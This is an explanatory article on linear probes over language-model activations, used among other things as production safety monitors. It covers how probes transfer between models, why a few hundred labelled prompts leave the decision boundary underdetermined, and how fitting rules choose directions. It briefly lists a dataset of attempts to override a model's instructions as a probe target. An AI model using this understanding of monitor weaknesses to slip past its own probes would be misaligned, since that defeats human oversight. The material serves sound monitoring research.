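# Transferring linear probes between language models: how the number of training prompts per concept limits the decision boundary

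## What a linear probe is and what it means to transfer one

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. Transferring a probe means training it on one model and then using it on another, without labelling new examples for the second model. Researchers often have only a few hundred labelled prompts, while the model represents each prompt with several thousand numbers, so the prompts leave much of the probe's decision boundary undetermined even before it is transferred.

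Probing began with image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers, because they take a measurement without changing the network. Developers now run probes on live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Probes are attractive because they add little cost: the model already computes its internal numbers, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a second language model reading all the same text could double the cost.

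### Activations, layers and the last token

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in every list, partly based on the lists for earlier tokens. The activation, or hidden state, is the list for one token after one layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the model has added up to that layer. The length of the list is the model's width, d.

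A prompt of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 1,600 activations, and a probe usually reads one of them. The last token is the common choice because each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. The choice of layer is more a matter of convention. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, read the activation 60% of the way through the layers, and Sadeghi and Becker read it at about 44%. Other probes use every token. For example, the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages the score over the whole text.

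### A probe that fits on graph paper

A linear probe consists of a direction w, which is a list of d numbers, and a threshold. To score an activation h, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the results (the dot product of w and h). If the score exceeds the threshold, the probe classifies the concept as present. A concept here is any yes-or-no property of a text or of the model's response to it.

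Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, so that every prompt is a point on graph paper. Two harmful requests are at (4, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones are at (1, 2) and (2, 4). The average harmful point is (4.5, 2) and the average harmless point is (1.5, 3), so the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one is (3, −1). With that arrow as w, the harmful requests score 3×4 − 1 = 11 and 3×5 − 3 = 12, the harmless ones score 1 and 2, and a threshold of 6.5 lies halfway between the two groups.

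The points that score exactly 6.5 form the decision boundary, a straight line through (2.5, 1) and (3.5, 4) at right angles to the arrow. A new request at (3, 1) scores 8 and falls on the harmful side. Raising or lowering the threshold shifts the line but doesn't change its angle, which depends only on w. Many other lines would also separate these four points without error, and using the arrow between the averages is one way to choose a line.

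Researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a direction without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The four requests form four pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. If the request at (5, 3) had scored 1.5 instead of 12, it would have ranked below the harmless request that scores 2, and the AUROC would have been 3/4. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

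### Thousands of numbers, hundreds of prompts

Real activations are much wider than two numbers. Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560, Gemma-4-12B of 3,840 and Llama 3.1 8B of 4,096, and w needs one number for each. The decision boundary is then a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the activation space, which nobody can draw, though the arithmetic stays the same. The labelled datasets are small by comparison. These are the training sets that Alpman and Altun used for five concepts:

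| Concept | Source of the labelled prompts | Labelled prompts (n) | Numbers in w per prompt, at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard or easy maths problem | MATH-500 | 108 | 38 |
| Harmful or benign request | JBB-Behaviors | 200 | 20 |
| Harmful or benign request | hh-rlhf | 300 | 14 |
| True or false answer | TruthfulQA | 300 | 14 |
| Attempt to override the model's instructions | xTRam1 | 392 | 10 |

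Throughout, n counts positive and negative examples together, so a balanced set of 300 holds 150 of each.

Some studies use more training prompts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained on roughly 470 to 600 examples for trivia questions and safety, and on 2,000 for predicting whether a model will solve a maths problem. Even 2,000 is below the width of every model in that comparison. With fewer prompts than dimensions, many boundaries usually fit the training data equally well, as the next section explains.

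### Why copying the numbers fails

The source model is the model the probe is trained on, and the target model is the model it is transferred to. The simplest way to transfer a probe is to copy w and the threshold, which requires both models to have the same width. For example, a w with 4,096 entries has no dot product with a Qwen3-4B activation, which has 2,560.

If the two models have the same width, the copied probe does produce a score, but that score can mislead because nothing in training ties, say, the 17th number of an activation to a particular meaning. Each model starts from random weights, and its later layers learn to use whatever arrangement its earlier layers produce. Alain and Bengio remarked that neurons might have entirely different roles even in two separately trained instances of the same network.

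In the graph-paper example, a second model might represent the same four requests in the same way, but with its two numbers in the opposite order. The harmful requests would then be at (1, 4) and (3, 5), and the harmless ones at (2, 1) and (4, 2). The copied direction (3, −1) gives the harmful requests scores of −1 and 4, and the harmless ones 5 and 10. Every harmful request scores below every harmless one, so the AUROC is 0, even though the second model separates the two kinds of request exactly as well as the first. Swapping the entries of w to (−1, 3) restores the original scores of 11, 12, 1 and 2.

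Bakker and Louizos ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width (4,096 numbers) and depth (32 layers). On trivia tasks, probes trained and used on the same model averaged an AUROC of 0.966. Probes copied from one model to the other averaged 0.480, no better than guessing, with individual results ranging from 0.196 to 0.695. When they described each activation by its angles to a shared set of texts instead of by its raw coordinates, the average for transfer between these two models rose to 0.940. This is only one pair of models, but the recovery is hard to explain unless both already contained most of the relevant information in different coordinates.

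### The usual transfer experiment

A transfer experiment must therefore relate the two sets of coordinates. Alpman and Altun ran such experiments on six models, which make 30 ordered pairs of source and target. Their test of a probe for harmful requests is typical.

They run the 200 labelled prompts from JBB-Behaviors through the source model and read one activation per prompt. They then compute w from these activations and their labels. None of these steps uses the target model.

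Next they run 600 sentences from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, through both models. These sentences, which serve as anchor texts, are unlabeled and need not relate to harm. Because both models process the same sentences, the researchers can use the 600 pairs of activations to compute a map from directions in one model's space to the corresponding directions in the other's. A later section compares several ways to compute this map. Applying the map to w gives the transferred probe, a list of numbers the same length as the target model's activation vector. Running it requires no more compute than running any other linear probe, and for a model of width 4,096 it takes up 16 kilobytes.

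To score the transferred probe, the researchers then run the target model on 450 new prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe requests that sound dangerous, and compute the probe's AUROC. They use the labels on these prompts only for scoring.

The transferred probe's AUROC alone doesn't show how much performance was lost in the transfer, because the concept might be hard to detect in the target. So the researchers also train a native probe, which uses the same 200 labelled prompts but the target's own activations. Both probes use the vector between the class averages as w. Over the first twelve pairs studied, the transferred probe reached a typical AUROC of 0.970 on XSTest, only 0.006 below the native probe's 0.976.

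The native probe serves as a basis for comparison in experiments, but it is often unavailable in practice. Anyone who still has the labelled prompts can train a probe directly on the new model, which Alpman and Altun say takes little compute and is usually preferable. They think transfer is useful when the labelled texts have been deleted, cannot leave an organisation for privacy reasons, or belong to an outside vendor.

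When the concept concerns the model's response, the same prompt can have different labels for the source and target models. In one of their safety tasks, Bakker and Louizos had each model answer the same prompts and used a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to label each prompt-answer pair as safe or unsafe. A transferred probe may therefore lose accuracy partly because the two models behave differently.

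### Retention

The usual summary of the comparison is retention: the share of the native probe's advantage over guessing that the transferred probe keeps. Since guessing already earns 0.5, the formula subtracts 0.5 from both values:

retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

If the transferred probe reaches 0.80 and the native probe 0.90, subtracting the chance level of 0.50 from each gives a retention of 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. Dividing 0.80 by 0.90 would overstate retention at 89%, and by that measure a probe at chance would retain 56%. With chance subtracted, retention is zero when the transferred probe is at chance and above 100% when it beats the native probe, which occasionally happens.

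The retention figure depends on which native probe is the denominator. On TruthfulQA, Alpman and Altun's transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.82. That is 86% retention against a native probe built by the same recipe, but only 74% against a native probe trained by logistic regression, which detects true answers better on the target. Bakker and Louizos instead compare against a same-model probe that takes angles to shared texts as input rather than raw activations. Retention figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

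Retention also makes transfer look better when the native probe is close to perfect, because AUROC changes little near 1 even when the scores become less well separated. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three models and found retention of 81% to 91%. When they converted the same AUROCs to a scale that measures the distance between positive and negative scores relative to their spread, retention was 65% to 79%.

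### Two sample sizes

The experiment uses two collections of text, and papers sometimes call both "samples". The n labelled prompts define the concept. Someone has to decide whether each one is harmful, true or difficult, so n is small. The N anchor texts relate the two models to each other. They need no labels and only have to be run through both models, so N can be large. Alpman and Altun used n between 108 and 392 and N between 600 and 20,000. Sadeghi and Becker computed their maps from 12,800 neutral texts. For sentiment, they had 2,000 labelled reviews and held out half for testing.

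If there are too few labelled prompts, w is unreliable even in the source model, and the native probe has the same problem. With too few anchor texts, the map is poor and distorts even a good w, but the native probe is unaffected because it needs no map. Adding anchor texts (N) cannot make up for a shortage of labelled prompts (n). When Alpman and Altun raised the number of anchor texts to 20,000, their probe for hard maths problems still relied on 108 labelled problems.

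The two numbers are especially easy to confuse when the same texts serve as both training prompts and anchors. In the safety tasks of Bakker and Louizos, the same 600 prompts serve both purposes, so n and N are equal. Training the probe requires labels for these prompts, but using them as anchors does not.

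## Why a few prompts do not fix a boundary in thousands of dimensions

In a model of width 4,096, a probe's direction w has 4,096 adjustable numbers. A training set of 50 prompts puts 50 conditions on w, one for each prompt's score. So w can change by any amount in at least 4,046 independent directions without changing any training score.

Because the score is a dot product, adding a vector v to w changes the score of an activation h by the dot product of v and h, which is zero if the two are at right angles. Fifty activations span at most 50 dimensions, so at least 4,096 − 50 = 4,046 independent directions are at right angles to all of them. Of the five datasets in the previous section's table, the largest (392 prompts) leaves at least 3,704 such directions and the smallest (108 prompts) at least 3,988.

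Two training prompts do not fix the boundary even in three dimensions. Suppose the harmful prompt is at (4, 1, 1) and the harmless one is at (1, 2, 2). A probe that uses the difference between them, w = (3, −1, −1), as its direction scores them 10 and −1, and the threshold halfway between is 4.5. The second and third coordinates are equal in both prompts, so the direction v = (0, 1, −1) is at right angles to both. Adding 3v to w therefore gives a second probe, (3, 2, −4), with the same training scores and threshold. The two probes fit the training prompts equally well, but they disagree about a new request at (3, 1, 2). The first scores it 6 and classifies it as harmful, while the second scores it 3 and classifies it as harmless.

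A proof in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) also uses the fact that any part of the weight vector w at right angles to the span of the data (all weighted sums of the data points) adds nothing to any data point's score.

### Any labels will fit

Free directions mean that a separating boundary, if one exists, is not unique. They don't guarantee that one exists, but Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that one does if there are few enough points, whatever their labels.

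His theorem applies to points in general position, meaning that they do not line up by coincidence. In two dimensions, for example, no three points may lie on one line. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points drawn from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction meet this condition with probability one. If there are n such points in d dimensions and n is at most d + 1, a flat boundary can separate the two classes however the points are labelled. At n = 2(d + 1), exactly half of all labellings are separable.

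On graph paper d is 2, so a straight line can separate every labelling of three points. The four requests from the previous section have 16 possible labellings, and a line can separate 14 of them. The two exceptions give (4, 1) and (2, 4) one label and (5, 3) and (1, 2) the other. No line can separate these pairs because the segments joining them cross. With five points, a line can separate 22 of the 32 labellings, and with six points, half of them (32 of 64).

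Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives these counts by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the existing points. If one of its separating boundaries can pass through the new point, then a tiny shift puts that point on either side, and the labelling extends to two separable labellings. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so the labellings that extend in two ways are as numerous as the separable labellings with one adjustable number fewer. Writing C(n, D) for the number of separable labellings of n points with D adjustable numbers, this gives

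C(n + 1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D − 1)

and, after repeated substitution, C(n, D) is twice the sum of the first D binomial coefficients of n − 1. Orhan counts boundaries through the origin. A threshold adds one adjustable number, so D = d + 1 for a probe.

For a model of width 4,096, every labelling is therefore separable up to 4,097 prompts. The share of labellings that are separable stays close to 100% for thousands more prompts, then falls quickly from about 98% at 8,000 prompts to 50% at 8,194 and 1% at 8,400.

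The same recursion shows that separating the training prompts does little to determine the label of a new one. When n is no larger than d, C(n, D − 1) equals C(n, D), so every labelling of the training set remains separable whichever label the next prompt gets. Häberle and Bölcskei call this ambiguous generalisation. It persists well beyond the point where separability is automatic. At 8,194 prompts, about 98% of the labellings that are still separable allow either label for the new prompt.

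### Why perfect training accuracy is no evidence

Every training set in the previous section has fewer prompts than the model has dimensions. Even if the labels in one of these sets were shuffled at random, some linear probe would classify all the training prompts correctly, unless the data contained duplicates or a similar coincidence. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model represents the concept.

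Separable training sets are common in practice. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six concept datasets at 28 layers each and found a boundary with no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. The true number could be higher, because some of the fits stopped before converging. Alain and Bengio worried about this when they introduced probes, warning that a probe's measurements would be meaningless if it could fit random labels. They suggested reducing the number of features first.

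The usual remedy is to test the probe on new prompts. Shuffled labels have no connection to the text, so a probe trained on them should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on new prompts, however well it fits its training prompts. An AUROC of 0.95 on new prompts shows that the activations contain usable information about the label.

Even that is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed that a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. They simulated inputs that depend on two hidden quantities and passed them through an untrained network with random weights. A linear readout recovered both quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. This works because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate nearly any smooth function of the inputs.

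Kutluozen and colleagues also did the reverse, predicting the features from the two quantities, and here the trained and untrained networks differed. At a width of 1,024, the two quantities explained 99% of the variance in the features of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the untrained network.

They then examined DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, on rendered scenes with people and animals in known positions. A linear readout of the model's features explained 88% of the variance in the positions. A readout from the same architecture with random weights explained up to 66% after its penalty was tuned. The positions, in turn, explained 18% of the variance in the pretrained features and 2% in the random ones. So the pretrained model had learned something about position, but most of the variation in its features reflected other things.

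These experiments used vision models, and language models might differ, but the theoretical argument is general. A probe can succeed whenever a flat boundary separates the concept at this layer, even if the concept isn't one of the main ways activations vary. The variation that the probe leaves out can matter when the probe is applied to a different kind of input.

### What happens to the free directions

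Probes trained on a few hundred prompts work even though thousands of directions are free. This is because the usual fitting rules set the probe's weights to zero along the free directions, rather than producing a random boundary among those that fit.

A mean-difference probe's w is one average of training activations minus another, so it lies within their span. In the three-dimensional example, w = (3, −1, −1) has a dot product of zero with the free direction (0, 1, −1).

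Ridge regression and ridge logistic regression also restrict w to the span of the training data, because they penalize the length of w. Any component of w at right angles to the training data adds length without changing any training score, so the best solution has none. The same is true of a maximum-margin classifier, which maximizes the gap between the classes relative to the length of w. These methods can still choose very different directions within the span, as the next section explains.

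Setting the free directions to zero is a sensible default, but it can still be wrong. Two kinds of error remain:

- Missing signal: part of the true difference between the classes lies outside the span of the training prompts, and the probe has no access to it.
- Sampling noise: within the span, w also reflects accidental differences between the particular positive and negative prompts in the dataset.

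### How far the estimated direction is from the true one

For the mean-difference probe, a short calculation gives the combined size of these errors. Let Δμ be the true difference between the class averages, as measured with unlimited prompts from the same source, and let ‖Δμ‖ be its length. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary among prompts with the same label. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of the d activation coordinates.

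The average of m independent activations differs from the true average by an error with an expected squared length of tr Σ / m. If the classes are balanced, each has n/2 prompts, so the expected squared error of each average is 2 tr Σ / n. The two errors are independent, so their expected squared lengths add up to 4 tr Σ / n.

The estimated direction is thus Δμ plus an error. If the error has components in many directions, it is nearly at right angles to Δμ, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of the estimate is about ‖Δμ‖² + 4 tr Σ / n. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is then

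cos² ≈ ‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + 4 tr Σ / n)

Nobody can observe this cosine directly, because Δμ is unknown. But a researcher can train two probes on separate sets of n prompts and compare them. Their errors are independent and nearly at right angles to each other, so the dot product of the two estimates is about ‖Δμ‖². Dividing by the two lengths gives

cosine between two estimates ≈ ‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + 4 tr Σ / n)

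This is the same expression without the square root. Two independent probes are therefore less aligned with each other than with Δμ. If each has a cosine of 0.9 with Δμ, their cosine with each other is about 0.81. Gao and colleagues derive the same squared relationship for ridge logistic probes, under a simplified model of the data.

Work outside language models also supports the underlying 1/n behaviour. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of several kinds of probe direction, including the difference of means, is inversely proportional to the number of randomly chosen negative examples. Their experiments on image, tabular, text and multimodal data showed roughly this decline.

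They treat the positive examples as fixed because those are hard to collect. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used image dataset, has about 50 positive examples. If the positives are themselves a sample, adding negatives alone has a limited benefit. With 25 positives and unlimited negatives, the squared error is still tr Σ / 25, half of what it would be with 25 of each.

### A worked example

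Suppose activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and the class averages are 4 apart. Then tr Σ is 4,096 and ‖Δμ‖² is 16. With 50 prompts, 4 tr Σ / n is about 328, so cos² is 16/344, or 0.047, and the cosine is 0.22.

The AUROC can be calculated from the cosine. If w has length 1, scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1, and the class means differ by 4 times the cosine, here 0.86. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of √2. It is above zero about 73% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.73.

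| Directions with variance 1 | Prompts (n) | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two estimates | AUROC on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

With the true direction, the AUROC would be 0.998.

In the first row, the two probes are almost at right angles to each other, yet both classify better than chance. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 with the true direction, so a cosine of 0.22 is low but far from random.

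Most of the error in that row comes from missing signal. With activations measured from the midpoint between the classes, only about 6% of the squared length of Δμ lies within the span of the 50 training prompts. In this example, no w within that span can have a cosine above about 0.24, and the mean-difference probe is already close to that limit. A better rule for fitting w within the span could therefore improve the probe very little here, whereas more prompts would help a lot.

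The last row changes only the number of directions that vary. Each activation still has 4,096 numbers, but all the variation within each class is in 50 dimensions, and the true difference between the classes lies within those same dimensions. Fifty prompts now give a higher AUROC than 500 did before.

### Effective dimension

Width alone therefore doesn't determine how many prompts a probe needs. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, tr Σ is k times that variance, and the formula becomes

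cos² ≈ s² / (s² + 4k / n)

where s is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. The required number of prompts grows in proportion to k and shrinks with the square of s. For example, halving the separation from 4 to 2 quadruples the number of prompts that a given cosine requires. It also lowers the best possible AUROC, from 0.998 to 0.92, which no number of prompts can repair.

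Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so k needs a less strict definition. A common choice is the participation ratio, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains this ratio as the number of equally active directions that would produce the same value. It is d if the activations vary equally in all directions and 1 if all the variation is along one line.

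Suppose 50 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,046 have variance 0.001. The participation ratio is about 58 and tr Σ is 54, so 50 prompts still give a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction. But the low-variance directions count equally in Cover's theorem, because w can have arbitrarily large entries there, so every labelling of 4,097 prompts is still separable.

The number of points at which most labellings stop being separable would change only if the small variances were exactly zero. Häberle and Bölcskei extended Cover's theorem to such cases and found that this number is twice the number of dimensions that the data span, regardless of the width. If the data are made up of several pieces, the piece that spans the fewest dimensions sets the limit. This is why an activation space can be nearly low-dimensional, and so easy to learn from, while shuffled labels remain perfectly separable.

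The available measurements suggest that effective dimensions are far below the width. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured how activations vary between prompts in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The region most closely tied to the next predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-token answer, and this number hardly changed with model width. Among the remaining directions, the participation ratio was between 28 and 64, depending on the model and the prompts. These ratios are probably somewhat low, since a participation ratio computed from m prompts can't exceed m − 1. They also describe variation across all prompts in a set, whereas the formula uses the variation within one class.

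Gao and colleagues' theory predicts that accuracy depends on the ratio of prompts to width. In 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the predicted accuracies rose and fell with the observed ones (the median correlation was 0.90). But they varied only the number of prompts within each comparison, not the width, so a theory based on effective dimension instead of width would predict the same trend.

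### What real datasets look like

Alpman and Altun split each training set in half, trained a mean-difference probe on each half, and computed the cosine between the two directions. This cosine is the agreement between two independent estimates in the formula, so we can solve it for the ratio of within-class variance to squared class distance, tr Σ / ‖Δμ‖².

| Concept dataset | Prompts per half | Split-half cosine | Implied tr Σ / ‖Δμ‖² |
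|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (harmful or benign) | 150 | 0.974 | 1.0 |
| JBB-Behaviors (harmful or benign) | 100 | 0.974 | 0.7 |
| TruthfulQA (true or false) | 150 | 0.948 | 2.1 |
| MATH-500 (hard or easy) | 54 | 0.781 | 3.8 |

In the worked example, this ratio is 256 when all 4,096 directions vary and 3.1 when only 50 do. The real datasets are all close to the second case or easier, which is why about a hundred prompts per half can give such stable directions in models with thousands of dimensions.

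These ratios don't test the formula, because each comes from a single cosine. They also apply only to the mean-difference probe, and other fitting rules can be much less stable on the same prompts. A split-half cosine measures only the error from having a finite sample. If the harmful prompts in a dataset all share an irrelevant feature, such as a particular phrasing, both halves contain it, so both probes will include it and the cosine won't reflect that error.

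The MATH-500 probe is the least stable of the four. Doubling its sample to the full 108 problems should raise the cosine between its direction and the true mean difference to about 0.94, yet its AUROC on the model it was trained on is only about 0.79. Hard and easy problems seem to overlap along this direction even when it is almost right, so sampling noise is probably not the main obstacle.

### Detecting a concept takes fewer prompts than fixing its direction

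In the second row of the worked example, a probe trained on 500 prompts has a direction 55 degrees from the true one but still reaches an AUROC of 0.95. The error in w reduces the gap between the classes from 4 standard deviations to 2.3, which is still enough to rank most pairs correctly. When the classes are far apart, a probe can lose much of that separation before its AUROC drops noticeably.

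The boundary depends much more on the choice of training prompts than the AUROC does. Two such probes, trained on separate sets of 500 prompts, have similar AUROCs, but their directions are about 71 degrees apart. With the threshold halfway between the classes, each gets about 87% of new prompts right, but they classify about 19% of them differently.

Transferred probes can also detect well while pointing in a different direction from the native probes. On MATH-500, Alpman and Altun's transferred probes had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the native probes, an angle of more than 80 degrees, but retention was about 95%. Too few prompts can't fully explain such a low cosine, since probes from the two halves of the same dataset had a cosine of 0.781 within one model. The rest must come from the map between the models and from differences in how the models represent difficulty.

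## How the fitting rule chooses among the boundaries that fit

The common fitting rules can choose quite different boundaries within the span of the training prompts, as the four requests on graph paper show. The mean-difference probe has the direction (3, −1) and a threshold of 6.5. A probe with the direction (2, −1) and a threshold of 3.5 also separates the requests, scoring both harmful ones 7 and both harmless ones 0. The two probes disagree about a new request at (4, 5). The first scores it 7 and classifies it as harmful, while the second scores it 3 and classifies it as harmless.

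The maximum-margin direction is (2, −1). Its gap in scores divided by the length of w is 7/√5 = 3.13, the largest for any direction, compared with 9/√10 = 2.85 for (3, −1). Only the prompts nearest the boundary determine this direction, whereas every prompt contributes equally to its class average.

### Logistic regression without a penalty

Logistic regression measures the distance m by which each training prompt's score lies on the correct side of the threshold. Each prompt adds log(1 + e^(−m)) to the loss, and fitting minimizes the average loss over w and the threshold. With the direction (2, −1) and a threshold of 3.5, all four requests have m = 3.5 and the average loss is 0.030. Doubling both w and the threshold leaves the boundary where it was, but m becomes 7 and the loss falls to 0.0009. Separable data therefore have no best w, because scaling up a separating w and its threshold always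 lowers the loss.

The result then depends on how the software searches. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studied gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts w by a small step that lowers the loss. It proved that the length of w grows without limit, but its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. A prompt's effect on w shrinks exponentially with m, so as w gets longer, the prompts nearest the boundary come to outweigh all the others.

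The convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the error in the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it. The loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t, and soon looks negligible.

If the search starts at w = 0 and the classes are balanced, the first step points exactly along the mean difference, because every prompt initially has equal influence on the step. A short run therefore gives a probe close to the mean-difference probe, and a long run moves towards the maximum-margin boundary. Two researchers with the same 200 prompts and the same loss could get noticeably different probes just because one stopped earlier.

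The theorem covers plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, can lead to a different direction. The limit also changes slightly if the software treats the threshold as one more weight, because the threshold then counts towards the length of w.

### Adding a penalty

Ridge logistic regression adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. This penalty grows as w lengthens, so there is a single finite solution, which depends on the strength of the penalty and no longer on when the search stops.

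Rosset and colleagues proved in 2004 that the solution approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Alpman and Altun point out that, on balanced, centred data, it approaches the mean-difference direction as the penalty grows. A strong penalty keeps w so short that every score stays close to the threshold, so all prompts influence w about equally, as in the first step of gradient descent.

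Rescaling the activations before fitting changes these directions. Gao and colleagues divide each of the d numbers by its standard deviation over the training prompts, fit the probe, and convert w back to the original units. A very strong penalty then gives the mean difference with each entry divided by that number's variance, rather than the plain mean difference, so noisy coordinates get less weight even with this penalty. Two papers that both use "ridge logistic regression" may therefore obtain different directions from the same activations.

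### Fisher's discriminant

The mean-difference probe doesn't account for how much activations vary within each class, so it can perform poorly. Suppose the activations are Gaussian and the class averages differ by 3 in each of two coordinates, but the within-class standard deviation is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The mean-difference probe weights the coordinates equally, so the noise in the second obscures the signal in the first, and the AUROC is only 0.66. A probe that gives the first coordinate 100 times as much weight reaches 0.98.

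Fisher's discriminant calculates those weights. Its direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each entry of Δμ by the variance of that coordinate. With correlations, it can also use one coordinate to cancel noise in another. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

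Σ is harder to estimate than Δμ. In a model of width 4,096, Δμ has 4,096 entries and Σ has about 8.4 million distinct ones. With few prompts, the estimate of Σ has no inverse. The training prompts' deviations from their class averages sum to zero within each class, so n prompts span at most n − 2 dimensions of within-class variation. With 200 prompts, the estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 3,898 directions, and Fisher's formula requires dividing by that variance.

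### From Fisher's discriminant to the mean difference

The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the variance in every direction before inverting:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. Along a principal direction with variance e, the formula divides the component of Δμ by e + λ. If λ is much larger than every variance, it divides all components by nearly the same number, so w(λ) points nearly along the mean difference. Lowering λ gives more weight to the directions in which prompts with the same label vary little. If Σ is invertible, w(0) is Fisher's discriminant.

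The effect of a given λ depends on the within-class variance, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average of that variance per dimension (tr Σ / d). In their experiments τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so λ = 1 would give almost the plain mean difference in Llama and almost no shrinkage in Gemma. Alpman and Altun use the same family but set the shrinkage with γ = λ / (λ + τ). It runs from 0 (no shrinkage) to 1 (the mean difference), and λ = τ corresponds to γ = 0.5.

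When Σ is singular, letting λ approach zero leaves only the part of Δμ at right angles to all the within-class deviations in the training set, so the limit is not Fisher's discriminant. The vector λw(λ) has the same direction as w(λ), and each of its components is the matching component of Δμ multiplied by λ / (e + λ), where e is the estimated variance in that direction. As λ approaches zero, this factor goes to 0 where e is positive, but it equals 1 where e is zero.

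In the example with four requests, each request differs from its class's average by (0.5, 1) in one direction or the other, so Σ has no variance at right angles to (1, 2). The mean difference (3, −1) is the sum of (0.2, 0.4), which is parallel to (1, 2), and (2.8, −1.4), which is at right angles to it. As λ goes to zero, only the second part remains, which points along (2, −1). This is also the maximum-margin direction here, because all four requests are equally close to the boundary.

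A direction at right angles to every within-class deviation gives all training prompts with the same label the same score. The separation looks perfect only because the sample is too small to show any within-class variance in that direction, and new prompts will vary along it. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) gives another example of a classifier with this property, the shortest w that fits the labels +1 and −1 exactly. Such a w nearly always exists when d is far above n.

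In practice, probes with an intermediate λ detect concepts best. Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, as well as the mean difference, on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They computed the directions from 2,944 labelled answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment. The best probe was near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples. The mean-difference probe reached only 0.60 to 0.89. In Gemma, the mean difference contains a large component that doesn't help detection, much like the noisy coordinate in the example above.

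Alpman and Altun found a smaller gap on TruthfulQA with 300 training prompts. Their native probe had an AUROC of 0.93 with γ = 0.9 (equivalent to λ = 9τ) and 0.87 with the mean difference, so even a heavily shrunk covariance estimate can help considerably.

### A theory of ridge probes

Gao and colleagues analyse how the direction found by ridge logistic regression depends on the number of prompts. They use a teacher-student model, in which a known "teacher" direction generates the labels and the "student" is a probe trained to recover that direction.

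Each activation in the model consists of p independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, where p is the width (written d elsewhere in this text). The dot product of the activation with the teacher direction determines the probability of a positive label. This probability is close to 1 when the dot product is large and positive, and close to 1/2 when it is near zero. The theory then lets the number of prompts n and the width p grow together at a fixed ratio δ = n/p. Classical statistics instead keeps p fixed as n grows, which suits probes less well because n is often below p.

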